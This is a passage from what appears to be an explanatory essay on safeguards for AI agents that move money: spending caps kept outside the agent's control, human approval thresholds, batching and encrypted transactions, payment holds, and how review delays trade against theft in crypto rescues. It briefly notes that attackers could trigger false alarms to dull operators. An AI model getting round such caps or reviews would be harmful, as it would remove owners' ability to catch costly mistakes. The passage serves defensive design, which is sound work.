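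Transfer caps are easy to set, and they work even when nobody has foreseen the particular mistake. Tests at Cornell Tech and Yale suggest that the caps have to be outside the agent's control. A cap on single transfers also needs a daily limit, because an agent that repeats an error can otherwise lose more than the cap. A dollar cap is hard to apply to tokens that are worth $441,000 on paper but only $40,000 in a quick sale. Counting them at the higher value is safer.

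Human approval is less reliable than it sounds. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated US missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it but trusted it instead. Someone who approves hundreds of routine payments a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that are large or can't be undone. For Lobstar Wilde, an approval threshold of $1,000 might have produced only one request that weekend.

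### Batch auctions and encrypted transactions

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied how traders compete on speed, using a futures contract and a fund that follow the same US share index. When the price of one moved first, a fast trader could profit from the outdated price of the other. These opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster trading affected who made the profit, but the typical profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

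They proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and filling them all at a single price. If a trader is faster than the others by a time δ and each interval lasts τ, the lead matters only when news arrives in the last δ of an interval, which is a share of

δ / τ

With intervals of a tenth of a second, a lead of one millisecond would matter only 1% of the time, so traders would have to compete on price instead of speed.

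Batching works less well for a rescue. Competition between buyers in a batch gets the seller a better price, but a rescue has no seller. If a rescuer and three bots claim the same vulnerable balance, only one of them can get it, and if the highest fee wins, the owner's money still goes to the validators. Ethereum's 12-second blocks already resemble batches in this respect, and rescuers still lose money to bidding. In the study of Base, shorter auctions reduced what searchers paid, so longer batches might even increase these losses.

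Encrypting pending transactions can stop bots from copying a rescue and getting ahead of it. The sender submits an encrypted transaction, the network fixes its place in the block, and only after that does a group of key holders release what is needed to read it. The key holders could still conspire to read it early, so the rescuer would have to trust them roughly as the Lien group trusted SparkPool.

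Encryption, like a private transaction, protects a rescue only if the rescue takes all the money at once. There seem to be no published tests of either method on a rescue, so the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence for a plain spending cap.

### Undoing a deletion and undoing a payment

A company has little reason to give up the ability to restore a database from a copy, because doing so takes nothing from anyone else. Reversing a payment, however, takes money from its current holder, which may be a shop that has already delivered the goods. The recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about 15 minutes, so a reversal after an hour would have taken the tokens from the buyers or required the recipient to pay.

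Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding doubtful transactions before this happens. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity. A second layer of software could temporarily freeze an account or transaction and collect evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. Nobody has tried this for a whole economy of agents, but Kelp's 24-hour pause on the address holding Yoink's rsETH was a small version of such a hold. The holds would have to be quick and fairly rare, because an honest recipient can't rely on a payment that software may still freeze.

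### When a delay stops a rescue

Some of these responses work against each other. Human approval is the clearest example, because the delay that lets a person catch a mistaken transfer also gives a thief time to steal the funds.

Suppose an agent proposes to move money to safety. Let e be the chance that the proposal is a mistake, h the chance that a person reviewing it would catch the mistake, and p the chance that a thief takes the money during the review. If a mistake loses as much as a good rescue saves, and the reviewer never rejects a good one, review is worthwhile when e is greater than

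p / (p + h)

At the rate estimated for SushiSwap, a ten-minute review would give a thief roughly a 3% chance of reaching the funds first. If the reviewer catches 80% of mistakes, review is worthwhile once more than about 3% of the agent's proposals are wrong. At Conic Finance, the thief's program was on the ledger for only 36 seconds before the theft, so a ten-minute review would certainly have come too late. Review would be worthwhile in that case only if more than 56% of the proposals were wrong, and nobody should run an agent that unreliable. A ten-minute review can therefore be sensible when nobody is exploiting a flaw yet, but useless once a theft has begun.

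The effect of a delay also depends on who has to wait. If only the defender does, the delay helps the thief. If every withdrawal has to wait a day and the owner can cancel one, the defender no longer needs to be faster than the thief. The month-long wait at The DAO helped the victims because it applied to the thief. A delay just postpones the loss if nobody can use it to cancel or repair anything.

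Encrypting pending transactions would also stop defenders from copying thefts, since their bots couldn't read them. Defenders would lose little, because most thieves already hide their transactions. BACKRUNNER could still respond to programs already on the ledger and to thefts that had already happened.

Bidding makes thefts harder to reverse because the fees soon spread among many innocent people, as they did after the SushiSwap theft. People who plan to reverse thefts on a network therefore have a reason to limit how much of a disputed balance anyone can spend on fees.

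Speed and approval conflict less when the agent can take only limited actions without approval. An owner could let an agent pause a contract or hold a payment immediately, but require a person's approval before it moves the money. A false alarm would then interrupt service for some hours instead of losing the deposits. An attacker might set off false alarms on purpose, either to shut the service down or to make its operators ignore the next alarm. The pause should therefore expire automatically unless a person approves an extension.
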